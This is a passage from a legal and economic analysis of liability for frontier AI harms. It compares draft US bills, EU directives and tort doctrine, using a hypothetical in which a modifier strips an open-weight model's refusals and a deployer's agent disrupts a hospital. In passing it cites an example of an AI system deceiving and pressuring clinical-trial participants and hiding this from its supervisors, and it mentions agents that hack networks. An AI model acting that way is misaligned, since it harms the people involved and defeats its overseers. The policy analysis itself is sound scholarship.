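The Act covers development and training as well as release, so it would avoid the dispute over whether OpenAI's research prototype had been "released". The victims of the July break-in would still have had no claim under it unless a court treated Hugging Face's servers as critical infrastructure, because nobody died and no reported loss came near $1 billion.

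The Belgian hospital has a similar problem. Two deaths and $40 million are far below the numerical thresholds, so the hospital would have to rely on the infrastructure clause. That clause uses a federal definition covering systems vital to the United States, and adds assets whose disruption would have "a debilitating impact" on the state that passed the Act. A hospital in Belgium fits neither category, though an identical attack on the only large hospital in A's home state might well qualify. Yet the Act does not otherwise require a local victim, because it applies whenever someone has accessed the model from within the state.

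The families could still have a claim because the Act totals deaths over twelve months. If A's models killed 98 other people in that period, the Belgian deaths would bring the total to 100, and the families could presumably sue along with everyone else. But they might not know for months whether they had a claim, and if the count stopped at 99, nobody would have one under the Act. The clause on lawsuits is also unclear, because it gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", and no single person suffers 100 deaths. A court would have to read the words as covering anyone who suffered part of the harm.

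Suppose the threshold is met. A frontier developer is someone who has carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A qualifies, but B would have needed a training run 10,000 times larger. The "chain of development" consists only of frontier developers, and Section 6 exempts everyone else, including hosts, deployers, resellers, cloud companies, end users and accredited universities, unless a frontier developer controls them. A would therefore pay the whole sum, and B, which removed the safeguard, would owe nothing under the Act.

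The computing test applies to the company, although the institute's summary describes it as a test for the model. Once a company meets the test, the Act also covers its smaller models if they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The Act would not cover a rival at all if it reached the same capability with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

If B had been another frontier developer, the Act would have made A and B jointly and severally liable, like two launching States. Whichever paid could recover a share from the other based on "proportionate causal contribution". That share is hard to calculate when A's training and B's alteration were each almost useless to an attacker without the other. The treaty's drafters were wiser to let partners agree on shares in advance and to make equal shares the default.

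The Act resembles nuclear law in placing liability without fault on a small group of rich companies. It stops short of full channelling, because the exempted companies remain liable under other laws. The hospital could still sue B and D for negligence. A would find it harder to recover from them, because the Act cancels any contract that makes a smaller company reimburse a frontier developer, and the right of contribution it creates applies only against other frontier developers. A would have to rely on the state's general law, which might not provide a remedy.

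### Where the Act is less than absolute

The bill imposes strict liability, although the web address that the institute gives for it contains the words "absolute liability". Section 5(d) also limits liability for open weights in two ways that the treaty does not. A developer that publishes weights is liable for catastrophic harm from any use of them, or of any model derived from them, only if the harm is "reasonably foreseeable" and occurs within five years of release.

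A foreseeability test would not help A much here. Everyone who publishes weights knows that some people will remove the refusals, and breaking into a network is an obvious use for the modified model. The test would help A more if someone combined the model with a laboratory method invented after its release and caused a kind of disaster nobody had imagined. The space treaty contains no such test, so the launching State would have to pay in the equivalent case.

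The five-year limit could produce disputes of its own. If A released the weights on 1 March 2027 and the attack came on 2 March 2032, the attack would fall a day outside the limit in Section 5(d). The hospital's lawyers could then turn to Section 5(b), which makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" and has no time limit or foreseeability test. Courts usually let a specific clause prevail over a general one, but the drafters could have settled the point in a few words. A's lawyers could also dispute whether Section 5(d) covers its model at all, because the section applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never defines except by excluding models built for a single task.

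Section 5(b) governs hosted models, so the Act is stricter with a company that keeps its model on its own servers than with one that releases the weights. One possible defense is that the first company can still monitor the model and withdraw it. But this difference also gives a developer with a dangerous model a reason to publish the weights and wait five years.

A could also raise causation as a defence. The Act excludes any developer whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury or judge could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it. A would argue that B's alteration and D's carelessness came between its release of the model and the two deaths. The reference to derived models in Section 5(d) makes that argument weak but not hopeless.

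Section 4 bars the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The text contains nothing about war, sabotage or a careless victim, but it calls frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", which probably brings in the common law's own limits. A might argue that a third party's act was highly extraordinary, though that defence failed in the Anchorage explosives case.

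### One word in the companion bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* takes the more conventional approach of treating a frontier model as a product and making its developer liable, as a manufacturer would be, if the model is defective. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so the Belgian victims could use it. It also applies to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, no matter when the developer released the model.

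A could escape liability by proving a "substantial alteration". It would bear the burden of proving both that B changed the model's behaviour or risks in a way A could not reasonably have foreseen at release, and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm. The bill removes most of this defence by excluding any alteration that A knew or should have known the release would make possible. The standard example of an excluded alteration is removing refusals from open weights.

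Whether B counts as a frontier developer depends on the bill. Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer must have completed a huge training run and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The companion bill requires only one of these conditions. B maintains a model that is capable enough to count, so under that bill it would be a frontier developer, and therefore a manufacturer, even though its training cost very little.

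H and D could be liable too, because the bill covers deployers and distributors, including those who host models in the course of business. Each is jointly and severally liable with A and B to the extent that its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The victims would have four possible defendants, compared with one under the ARCH Act, but they would have to prove a defect first.

The bill would give them some help with that, because the court must consider, among other things, whether the refusals were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning and whether A tested for this before publishing. If $20,000 was enough to remove the refusals, the hospital has a good argument that the model was defective. A might reply that no other open-weight model was any better, but under the bill that would not be enough by itself. Another rule, which would have been useful to Canada in 1978,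 requires A to keep its test results and incident reports for six years and lets the court assume that any that A cannot produce would have counted against it.

### Europe's product rules

The European Union already has such a law, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after that date. If A had published its weights earlier, the families would have to rely on the rules from a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

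Suppose A published the model in January 2027 and Belgian law applies. The families must show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the deaths. A court can presume either point if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the point is at least likely. The hospital cannot claim its $40 million repair bill, by far the largest loss in the case, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally.

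The directive also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free would be exempt. A would probably not be exempt if it publishes weights to draw customers to its paid services, and a licence that restricts how people use the weights may not count as open source. B gives its model away to advertise its consulting, so it would probably not be exempt either. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software.

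Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules already define which changes are substantial, a modification counts only if it increases the risk and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment. B seems to qualify, but if A had written in that assessment that people would strip out the refusals, B could argue that its change was not substantial. To make B liable even then, a drafter would have to remove the condition about foresight.

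B's liability as a manufacturer would not release A from its own. A could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it published the weights, because the refusals worked on that day. The families would answer that the defect was how easily the refusals could be removed. If the court agreed, and held B liable too, each would owe the families the full amount, and A could not use somebody else's contribution to the harm to pay less. A might still rely on the directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although Member States may restrict it.

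H would usually avoid liability, because the directive applies to platforms and distributors mainly when they present the product as their own or cannot identify a supplier. D sold a service rather than software, so the families would probably have to sue it under ordinary Belgian law and prove fault.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that sort of claim easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, now argue that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology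 policy, says the AI Act is enough. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers under that Act and fine them, but a fine would not help the hospital pay for its repairs.

### When a modifier becomes a developer

The AI Act deals with B differently. It requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it and, for the most capable models, to assess serious risks and report incidents, among other duties. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission proposed treating a modifier as a provider if the modifier's training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

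A third of the computation used to train A's model is about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly 6,700 times the 10<sup>22</sup> that B used. If a modifier cannot find out how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for the most capable models. That lower figure is still more than 300 times what B used. So B has no duties as a provider. A's duties concern the model it released, but they include considering how others may misuse it.

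This test decides who must document and test a model and who answers to the AI Office, but not who compensates a victim. It may still affect compensation indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the AI Act's duties counted as such rules, a breach by A would make the families' case easier, but B had no such duties to breach.

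California's Senate Bill 1047 used a similar threshold for a different purpose. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. If someone fine-tuned such a model with less than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or for less than $10 million, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it. Anyone who exceeded both figures became the developer of a new covered model.

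B's run was 3,000 times too small to make it a developer, so A would have had to take reasonable care that versions like B's did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack. The hospital could not have sued A under the bill, which left enforcement to the state's attorney general. Even so, unlike the Commission's test, the derivative rule made somebody answerable for every altered version. For small alterations, it was the company that trained the base model.

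Newsom objected that a law based on size and cost could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The example supports him on this point, because B's alteration took very little computation but changed almost everything about what the model would do for an attacker. Computation is a reasonable way to identify companies like A, but a poor measure of how much danger a modifier has added.

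Making A answer for B also faces a more basic objection. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that a developer's obligations should reflect what it knows and controls, and that lawmakers too often imagine one company in charge of a product from design to use. Slater's example is a California law on checking users' ages that would have burdened volunteers who maintain free operating systems. Legislators later exempted software that people may copy, redistribute and modify. On this principle, D should pay first because it controlled the agent, and B second because it knew exactly what it had removed, whereas A knew only that somebody would probably do something similar.

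The principle suits age checks better than it suits liability for deaths. A had complete control until it published the weights, and gave it up by choice. If giving up control reduced a developer's liability, the developer would be best protected after publishing the weights, the one decision that nobody can reverse. Slater's argument is a good reason to claim from D and B before A, but a weak reason to let A off when they cannot pay.

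### The American proposals of autumn 2026

After the summer's incidents, the Trump administration argued that existing liability law would make AI companies act responsibly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports lawyers' doubts that current law makes creators liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In the example, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at A, B or D intended to enter the hospital's network.

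In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could require developers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). This would be a fault standard administered by a regulator. 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, names the senators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It adds that Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and that President Trump had hinted he would not sign such a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which could cancel a law like the ARCH Act in any state that had passed it.

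On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents. Its chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, gave a similar example, in which an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, and said the people who recklessly made the product should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also quotes Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who thought the common law flexible enough to deal with AI. But he pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

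Hawley did not go that far. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced, would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), adds that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage, and a developer if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

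The operator's test and the developer's test both require fault. D would probably avoid liability as operator unless it had seen its agent go wrong before. The developer's test is easier for the hospital to meet, but a court would have to decide who "developed" the agent, because A trained the model, B altered it and D built the agent that uses it. If the court chose A, the case would depend on whether the model's refusals were a reasonable safeguard, given that B could remove them. The hospital would lose if A had taken every usual precaution.

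An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, deals more carefully with the chain of developers. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies the product (the Senate Judiciary Committee's section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). B would therefore be a developer alongside A, and no computing threshold would exempt B.

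Hawley and Durbin's bill has an unusual rule for deployers. If the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money. If the developer is in court and solvent, the judge dismisses the deployer from the case, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. France also wanted a reserve debtor, to back up the launcher. The bill gives that role to the deployer, the party at the end of the chain, whose name the victim is most likely to know.

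In the example, the hospital would sue A and B for a defective design. If the court found the defect was B's alone, and B was insolvent, D would have to pay in B's place. This protects the hospital only up to D's $9 million of insurance. The rule protects victims better when the deployer is a bank or a large software company, and it gives such a company a reason to avoid models from developers nobody can sue. The bill would also require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive legal papers, and the attorney general to keep a public list of those agents. A volunteer abroad who uploads a model anonymously is unlikely to comply.

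A draft in the House comes closer to the treaty's standard. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would remove the hospital's greatest difficulty in a case against A.

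### Is advanced AI ultrahazardous?

Courts could impose strict liability without any of these bills. American judges already do so for activities they consider ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI qualifies because developers themselves accept that guardrails are imperfect, so some risk to computer systems remains however careful they are. A strict rule would also spare judges and juries from having to use the latest research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Dembling made the same point about satellites in 1970.

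Porcaro and the Future of Life Institute start from the same doctrine but place liability at opposite ends of the chain. Porcaro suggests making the provider that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, whereas the ARCH Act exempts both and makes the developer liable. Under Porcaro's version, D would pay, and H would also be liable if it had run the model for D instead of only storing the files. New Mexico holds those who use explosives strictly liable but not those who make them, which supports Porcaro's choice. The hospital would do better under the institute's approach because A has more money than D.

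Porcaro admits that the case is not a "slam-dunk", since courts have traditionally judged an activity ultrahazardous by its risk of physical harm. The two deaths meet that test, but the scrambled records may not, and the pumps were stopped without being broken. The families might therefore recover under the doctrine while the hospital recovered little or none of its $40 million. Porcaro thinks judges could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical injury, and that state legislatures could extend it by statute. The ARCH Act does this by including disruption of infrastructure, even if nothing physical breaks.

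The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the successor to the summary of American law that the Alaska court consulted, raises two further obstacles. An activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A could argue that this attack needed a careless deployer and a hospital with a forgotten connection, and that ordinary care by either would have prevented it. The activity must also not be in common usage. D's activity looks common because millions of people use language models every day, but A's does not, since very few companies train frontier models. The institute has therefore chosen the more suitable defendant under that test, and Porcaro's rule would have to be limited to unusual uses, such as agents that probe other people's networks.

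### Who would pay for the hospital

The table assumes that each rule applies to the accident and that a court has power over all four companies.

| Rule | A (trained the model) | B (removed the refusals) | H (hosted the files) | D (ran the agent) | Main obstacle for the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching State rule | No, the United States pays | No, but Canada pays too if the upload was a launch | No | No, but Canada pays too if starting the agent was a launch | Belgium must bring the claim |
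| France's 1968 proposal, applied to companies | Only if nobody can identify B and D | Yes | Only if nobody can identify B and D | Yes | B and D cannot pay it all |
| ARCH Act | Yes, if the harm is catastrophic | No | No | No | The harm is below the thresholds |
| Institute's product liability bill | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Proof of a defect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably | Probably | Rarely | Probably not | Proof of a defect, and no claim for the hospital |
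| Commission's computing test | No | No | No | No | Sets duties, not compensation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only if careless | No | No | No | Victims cannot sue, and the harm is too small |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if its design was defective | Yes, if its change was defective | Unlikely | Only in place of a developer who cannot pay | Proof of a defect |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Only if its safeguards were unreasonable | Only if its safeguards were unreasonable | Unlikely | Only if it knew of the danger | Proof of fault |
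| Porcaro's proposal | Not as the trainer | No | Only if it ran the model | Yes | Doubt about non-physical loss |

B's treatment varies most. For the same conduct, B pays first under France's proposal and nothing under the ARCH Act. The institute has a practical reason for leaving B out, since a firm that can raise $1 million adds little to what A can pay. But exempting small modifiers also lets B strip the refusals from the next model without worrying about strict liability. A drafter could keep A as the main source of compensation and still let A recover from B, up to what B can afford. That would require lifting the ARCH Act's ban on indemnities, at least for companies that remove a safeguard on purpose.

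The thresholds matter more to these victims than the choice among the four companies. The ARCH Act is the only American bill in the table that would make A pay without proof of fault or a defect, and it would leave this hospital with nothing. Lowering the thresholds to a single death or, say, $10 million of damage would cover this case. It would also cover many smaller accidents, some involving models no more dangerous than ordinary software, which would make it harder to argue that frontier AI resembles blasting. The treaty never needed a threshold because falling satellites are rare. A drafter who wants to cover the two Belgian families and keep the number of claims manageable could set a low threshold for deaths and a higher one for monetary damage.

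## Economic models and insurance: what absolute liability would change

If Company A expects to pay for accidents like the one at the Belgian hospital, it might spend more on safeguards, keep the weights to itself or decide not to train the model. The standard economic model for predicting such choices supports absolute liability for a developer that can pay for any harm and collects all the benefits of its work. Its conclusions differ for a developer that could go bankrupt and for one that gives its weights away.

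### Care and the decision to release

The economic model distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with an example from the economist Steven Shavell. A truck driver takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Even if the driver is careful, the extra miles put pedestrians at more risk. Under a fault rule, the driver pays only for careless driving, and hardly any judge would let a jury treat the choice of route as careless. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the way, and so would take the long route only if the view was worth more than the added risk to others.

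For an AI developer, care means testing and safeguards, and the decision to release corresponds to the choice of route. If a released model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) would be $100 million a year. Safety work costing $20 million a year that cut the chance to 0.5 per cent would be worthwhile, because it would halve the expected harm, saving $50 million a year.

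A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would do the safety work under either rule. Under a fault rule, it would face expected damages of $100 million if it skipped the work, provided that victims could prove the omission and a court found it careless, and none if it did the work. Under absolute liability, the developer would pay for accidents whether or not it did the work, but doing it would cut expected damages from $100 million to $50 million.

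The two rules differ in who bears the $50 million a year of expected harm that remains. If the release earns the developer $30 million a year after the cost of care, and benefits nobody else, it leaves the world $20 million a year worse off. A careful developer would still release the model under a fault rule, because it would owe nothing for accidents. Under absolute liability, it would expect to lose $20 million a year and would not release the model.

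In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil relies on this difference. When someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer does all the standard testing and someone then tricks the model into running a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

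Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In 1951 a British judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

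Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, so the contrast between the rules is less sharp than in the standard economic model. But the hospital would have to persuade a court that the whole release was a mistake, and the developer could point to millions of satisfied users and to rivals that had released similar models. Judges sometimes refuse to let a jury condemn an entire product. Absolute liability leaves the developer to judge whether the release is a mistake, and the developer knows more about the model than a court will and has its own money at stake.

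Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also argues that making developers pay for every accident would give them a reason to invent safeguards that no court would have thought to require. A fault rule mostly requires developers to adopt established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliable.

### When the developer cannot pay

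A developer cannot lose more than it owns. If the developer in the example has $2 billion in assets, its expected liability is $20 million a year without the safety work (1 per cent of $2 billion) and $10 million with it. The work would cost the developer $20 million and save it only $10 million, so under absolute liability it would skip work that would have spared the public $50 million of expected harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists this problem among the main limits of liability law and recommends safety regulation to deal with it.

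Ramakrishnan argues that a fault rule works better when a developer might go bankrupt, because a careful developer is not liable at all. In the example, the safety work would save the developer the whole $20 million of expected liability under a fault rule, twice as much as under absolute liability. A developer with more than $2 billion would therefore do the work under a fault rule, but it would need more than $4 billion to do so under absolute liability.

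That advantage depends on victims being able to prove that the developer skipped the work. If they had only an even chance of proving it, expected liability would fall by half, and the developer would need more than $4 billion under the fault rule as well. The actual chance may be lower, since Hugging Face's evidence of carelessness came mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

Ramakrishnan also gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can reduce the chance to 1 per cent for $10 million, to 0.5 per cent for $50 million or to 0.1 per cent for $200 million. Each figure in the table, in millions of dollars, is the cost of care plus the expected liability or, in the last column, plus the expected harm. The figures in the fault column apply if courts treat the $50 million programme as reasonable care and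 always detect anything less.

| Spending on care | Cost to developer under absolute liability | Cost to developer under a fault rule | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 200 | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The developer's cheapest choice is the $10 million programme under absolute liability and the $50 million programme under the fault rule, so Ramakrishnan's point holds. But neither rule leads the developer to choose the $200 million programme, which would be best for society. If courts demanded that programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose the $10 million one instead, because it would not pay $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million. In this example, the fault rule's incentive to adopt the most expensive programme is much too weak, although Ramakrishnan considers it significant.

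The launching State rule avoids part of the problem, since a government can pay far more than a company. However, Weil points out that officials usually respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. To change a developer's behaviour, a liable government would have to pass the cost on to the developer, which could still pay only as much as its assets allow.

### Charging for near misses

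Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for, so Weil proposes charging developers when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe might have happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each of the 100 participants $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

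The space treaty has nothing like this, because it only restores victims to their earlier position. When Cosmos 954 scattered its reactor over the Canadian north, Canada claimed only for its clean-up, even though the debris could have fallen on a city.

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In the example the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that had not happened. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong.

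A bigger difficulty is that an award of $2 billion matches the risk only if a near miss is certain to come first. If only one such system in ten ever produced a near miss, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected loss, and the award would have to rise to $20 billion. Weil recognises this problem, noting that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten near misses, only ten times that sum.

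Weil also accepts that a developer might prevent the smaller accidents in ways that do little to prevent the catastrophe. The developer would also be far more tempted to hide those accidents if one could lead to a bill for billions of dollars, so a duty to report incidents would matter even more.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

In the standard model, absolute liability leads a developer to the right decision about release only if it collects the benefits as well as paying for the harm. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. That fairly describes a subscription service. When a developer publishes a model's weights, however, many of the benefits go to others who pay it nothing, such as researchers who study the model's safety, firms that want to keep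 their data on their own computers, and small companies that would otherwise depend on a few large suppliers.

If the developer releases the same model with open weights, it still earns $30 million a year after the cost of care, perhaps by attracting customers to its paid services. The release is also worth $200 million a year to other people. The expected harm after care is $50 million a year, so society gains $180 million a year overall. Under absolute liability, the developer would give up the release despite this benefit, because it would earn $30 million and owe an expected $50 million.

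The answer changes with the size of the possible harm. This table assumes that the yearly chance of the harm stays at 0.5 per cent, that the developer can pay in full, and that courts applying the fault rule consider only how much care the developer took.

| Harm if it happens | Expected harm per year | Net gain to society | Fault rule | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $20 million | $210 million | Released | Released |
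| $10 billion | $50 million | $180 million | Released | Withheld |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $30 million | Released | Withheld |
| $100 billion | $500 million | −$270 million | Released | Withheld |

Absolute liability leads to the wrong result when the possible harm is between $6 billion and $46 billion, and the fault rule does so above $46 billion. A legislator who mainly fears catastrophes therefore has a better case for absolute liability than one thinking of ordinary accidents. A developer with only $2 billion in assets would release the model in all four rows under either rule, because its expected liability could never exceed $20 million a year, even if it skipped the safety work.

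Supporters of strict liability can reply, as an English judge did in 1880, that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, its owner should stop using it. Ramakrishnan answers that markets do not properly reward every useful product. Fear of liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, although they did far more good than harm.

Weil and Shavell would use subsidies to cover the benefits that developers aren't paid for. In the example, a grant of $200 million a year, equal to the value that other people receive, would make the developer's choice the best one for society in every row. The developer would release the model when the possible harm was $40 billion and withhold it at $100 billion. But a government would have to know the value of the release to set the grant, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that any figure would be a guess.

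Ramakrishnan has a more subtle objection. A developer decides whether to release a model and which requests the model will refuse. Suppose that answering a certain kind of question about software flaws is worth $5 million a year to users, adds $1 million of expected harm and earns the developer nothing. A developer under strict liability would make the model refuse. A general grant would not change that decision, because the developer would receive the grant whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for answering those particular questions would change it, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will ever create one.

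Open weights also cause harm that no liability rule would cover. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a Llama model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up. This puts pressure on OpenAI to hurry, so it takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay, because the chain of causes is too long. If such effects are large, the $200 million of unpaid benefits overstates the case for release. Nobody has measured these harms or the unpaid benefits well enough to say which are larger.

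A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. The narrower rule would spare the model's developer. Under the test that the British and Indian delegates favoured for satellites, the developer might have to pay, because the theft would not have happened without the lessons.

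Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to fall on one side, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to place, as is one that finds them only in simple software. Publishing even a dangerous model may do more good than harm once many similar ones exist, if defenders use it to repair their systems faster than attackers exploit them. A legislator could draw the line with controlled experiments comparing attackers' success with and without the model, but those experiments would not measure the benefit to defenders.

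### Keeping fault but moving the burden of proof

Much of the case for absolute liability rests on the difficulty of proving carelessness. Dembling considered an intermediate rule for satellites that would ease this difficulty by making the defendant disprove carelessness. Airlines already face a rule like this for some accidents. Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for a model that malfunctions by doing what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and a court might even require the developer to disprove it.

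This would have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI would have had to explain why it restarted its tests after several warnings. OpenAI would also have kept a reason to be careful, since proving that it had taken care would have freed it from liability. The hospital would still lose its case against a developer that had been careful.

Somebody must bear the loss, and the hospital's patients had even less control over the model than the developer did. This answers the objection that it is unfair to charge a developer that did everything it could, given that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. The comparison with blasting can also be challenged, because everyone has seen what dynamite does, while experts disagree about whether AI will cause catastrophes at all. That objection is weaker than it looks, because developers who expect no catastrophe will never have to pay for one if they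 are right, although they may still pay high premiums to insurers who are less sure.

The choice of liability rule also affects evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that a fault rule could discourage developers from investigating risks, because their records might later help prove negligence. They suggest strict liability for some risks as one remedy. In the later article, Ramakrishnan doubts this would help much, since evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan also sees a drawback in strict liability, which gives victims less reason to uncover a company's internal decisions because they need not prove carelessness. Exposing those decisions can hurt the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act.

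### Insurers as regulators

A law could make developers insure against harms they could not pay for themselves. Suppose the developer with $2 billion in assets must carry $5 billion of cover, and its insurer charges exactly the expected loss. Without the safety work, the premium is 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. With the work, it is $25 million. Spending $20 million on the work now saves the developer $25 million in premiums, so it does the work. The work also reduces the expected loss of its own assets, which are still at risk above the insured amount, by $10 million. After a $10 billion accident, victims would receive $7 billion instead of $2 billion.

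This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer is being careful. If it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, the work again saves only $10 million, and the developer skips it.

Compulsory insurance would also stop the open-weight release that benefits the public. After doing the safety work, the developer would pay $25 million in premiums and face $10 million of expected loss from its own assets, a total of $35 million against earnings of $30 million. Without insurance, it would have released the model carelessly. A legislator who requires insurance for open weights therefore has more reason to subsidise the useful releases.

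*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent harm as well as pay for it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay. Insurers try to counter this by adjusting premiums, inspecting their customers and refusing cover. According to Trout, they try hardest when they sell a few very large policies against catastrophes, because a single claim could ruin them. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

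Specialists do better than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for instance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by an engineering score. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, also have a good record. Studies suggest that pollution insurance reduced large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse.

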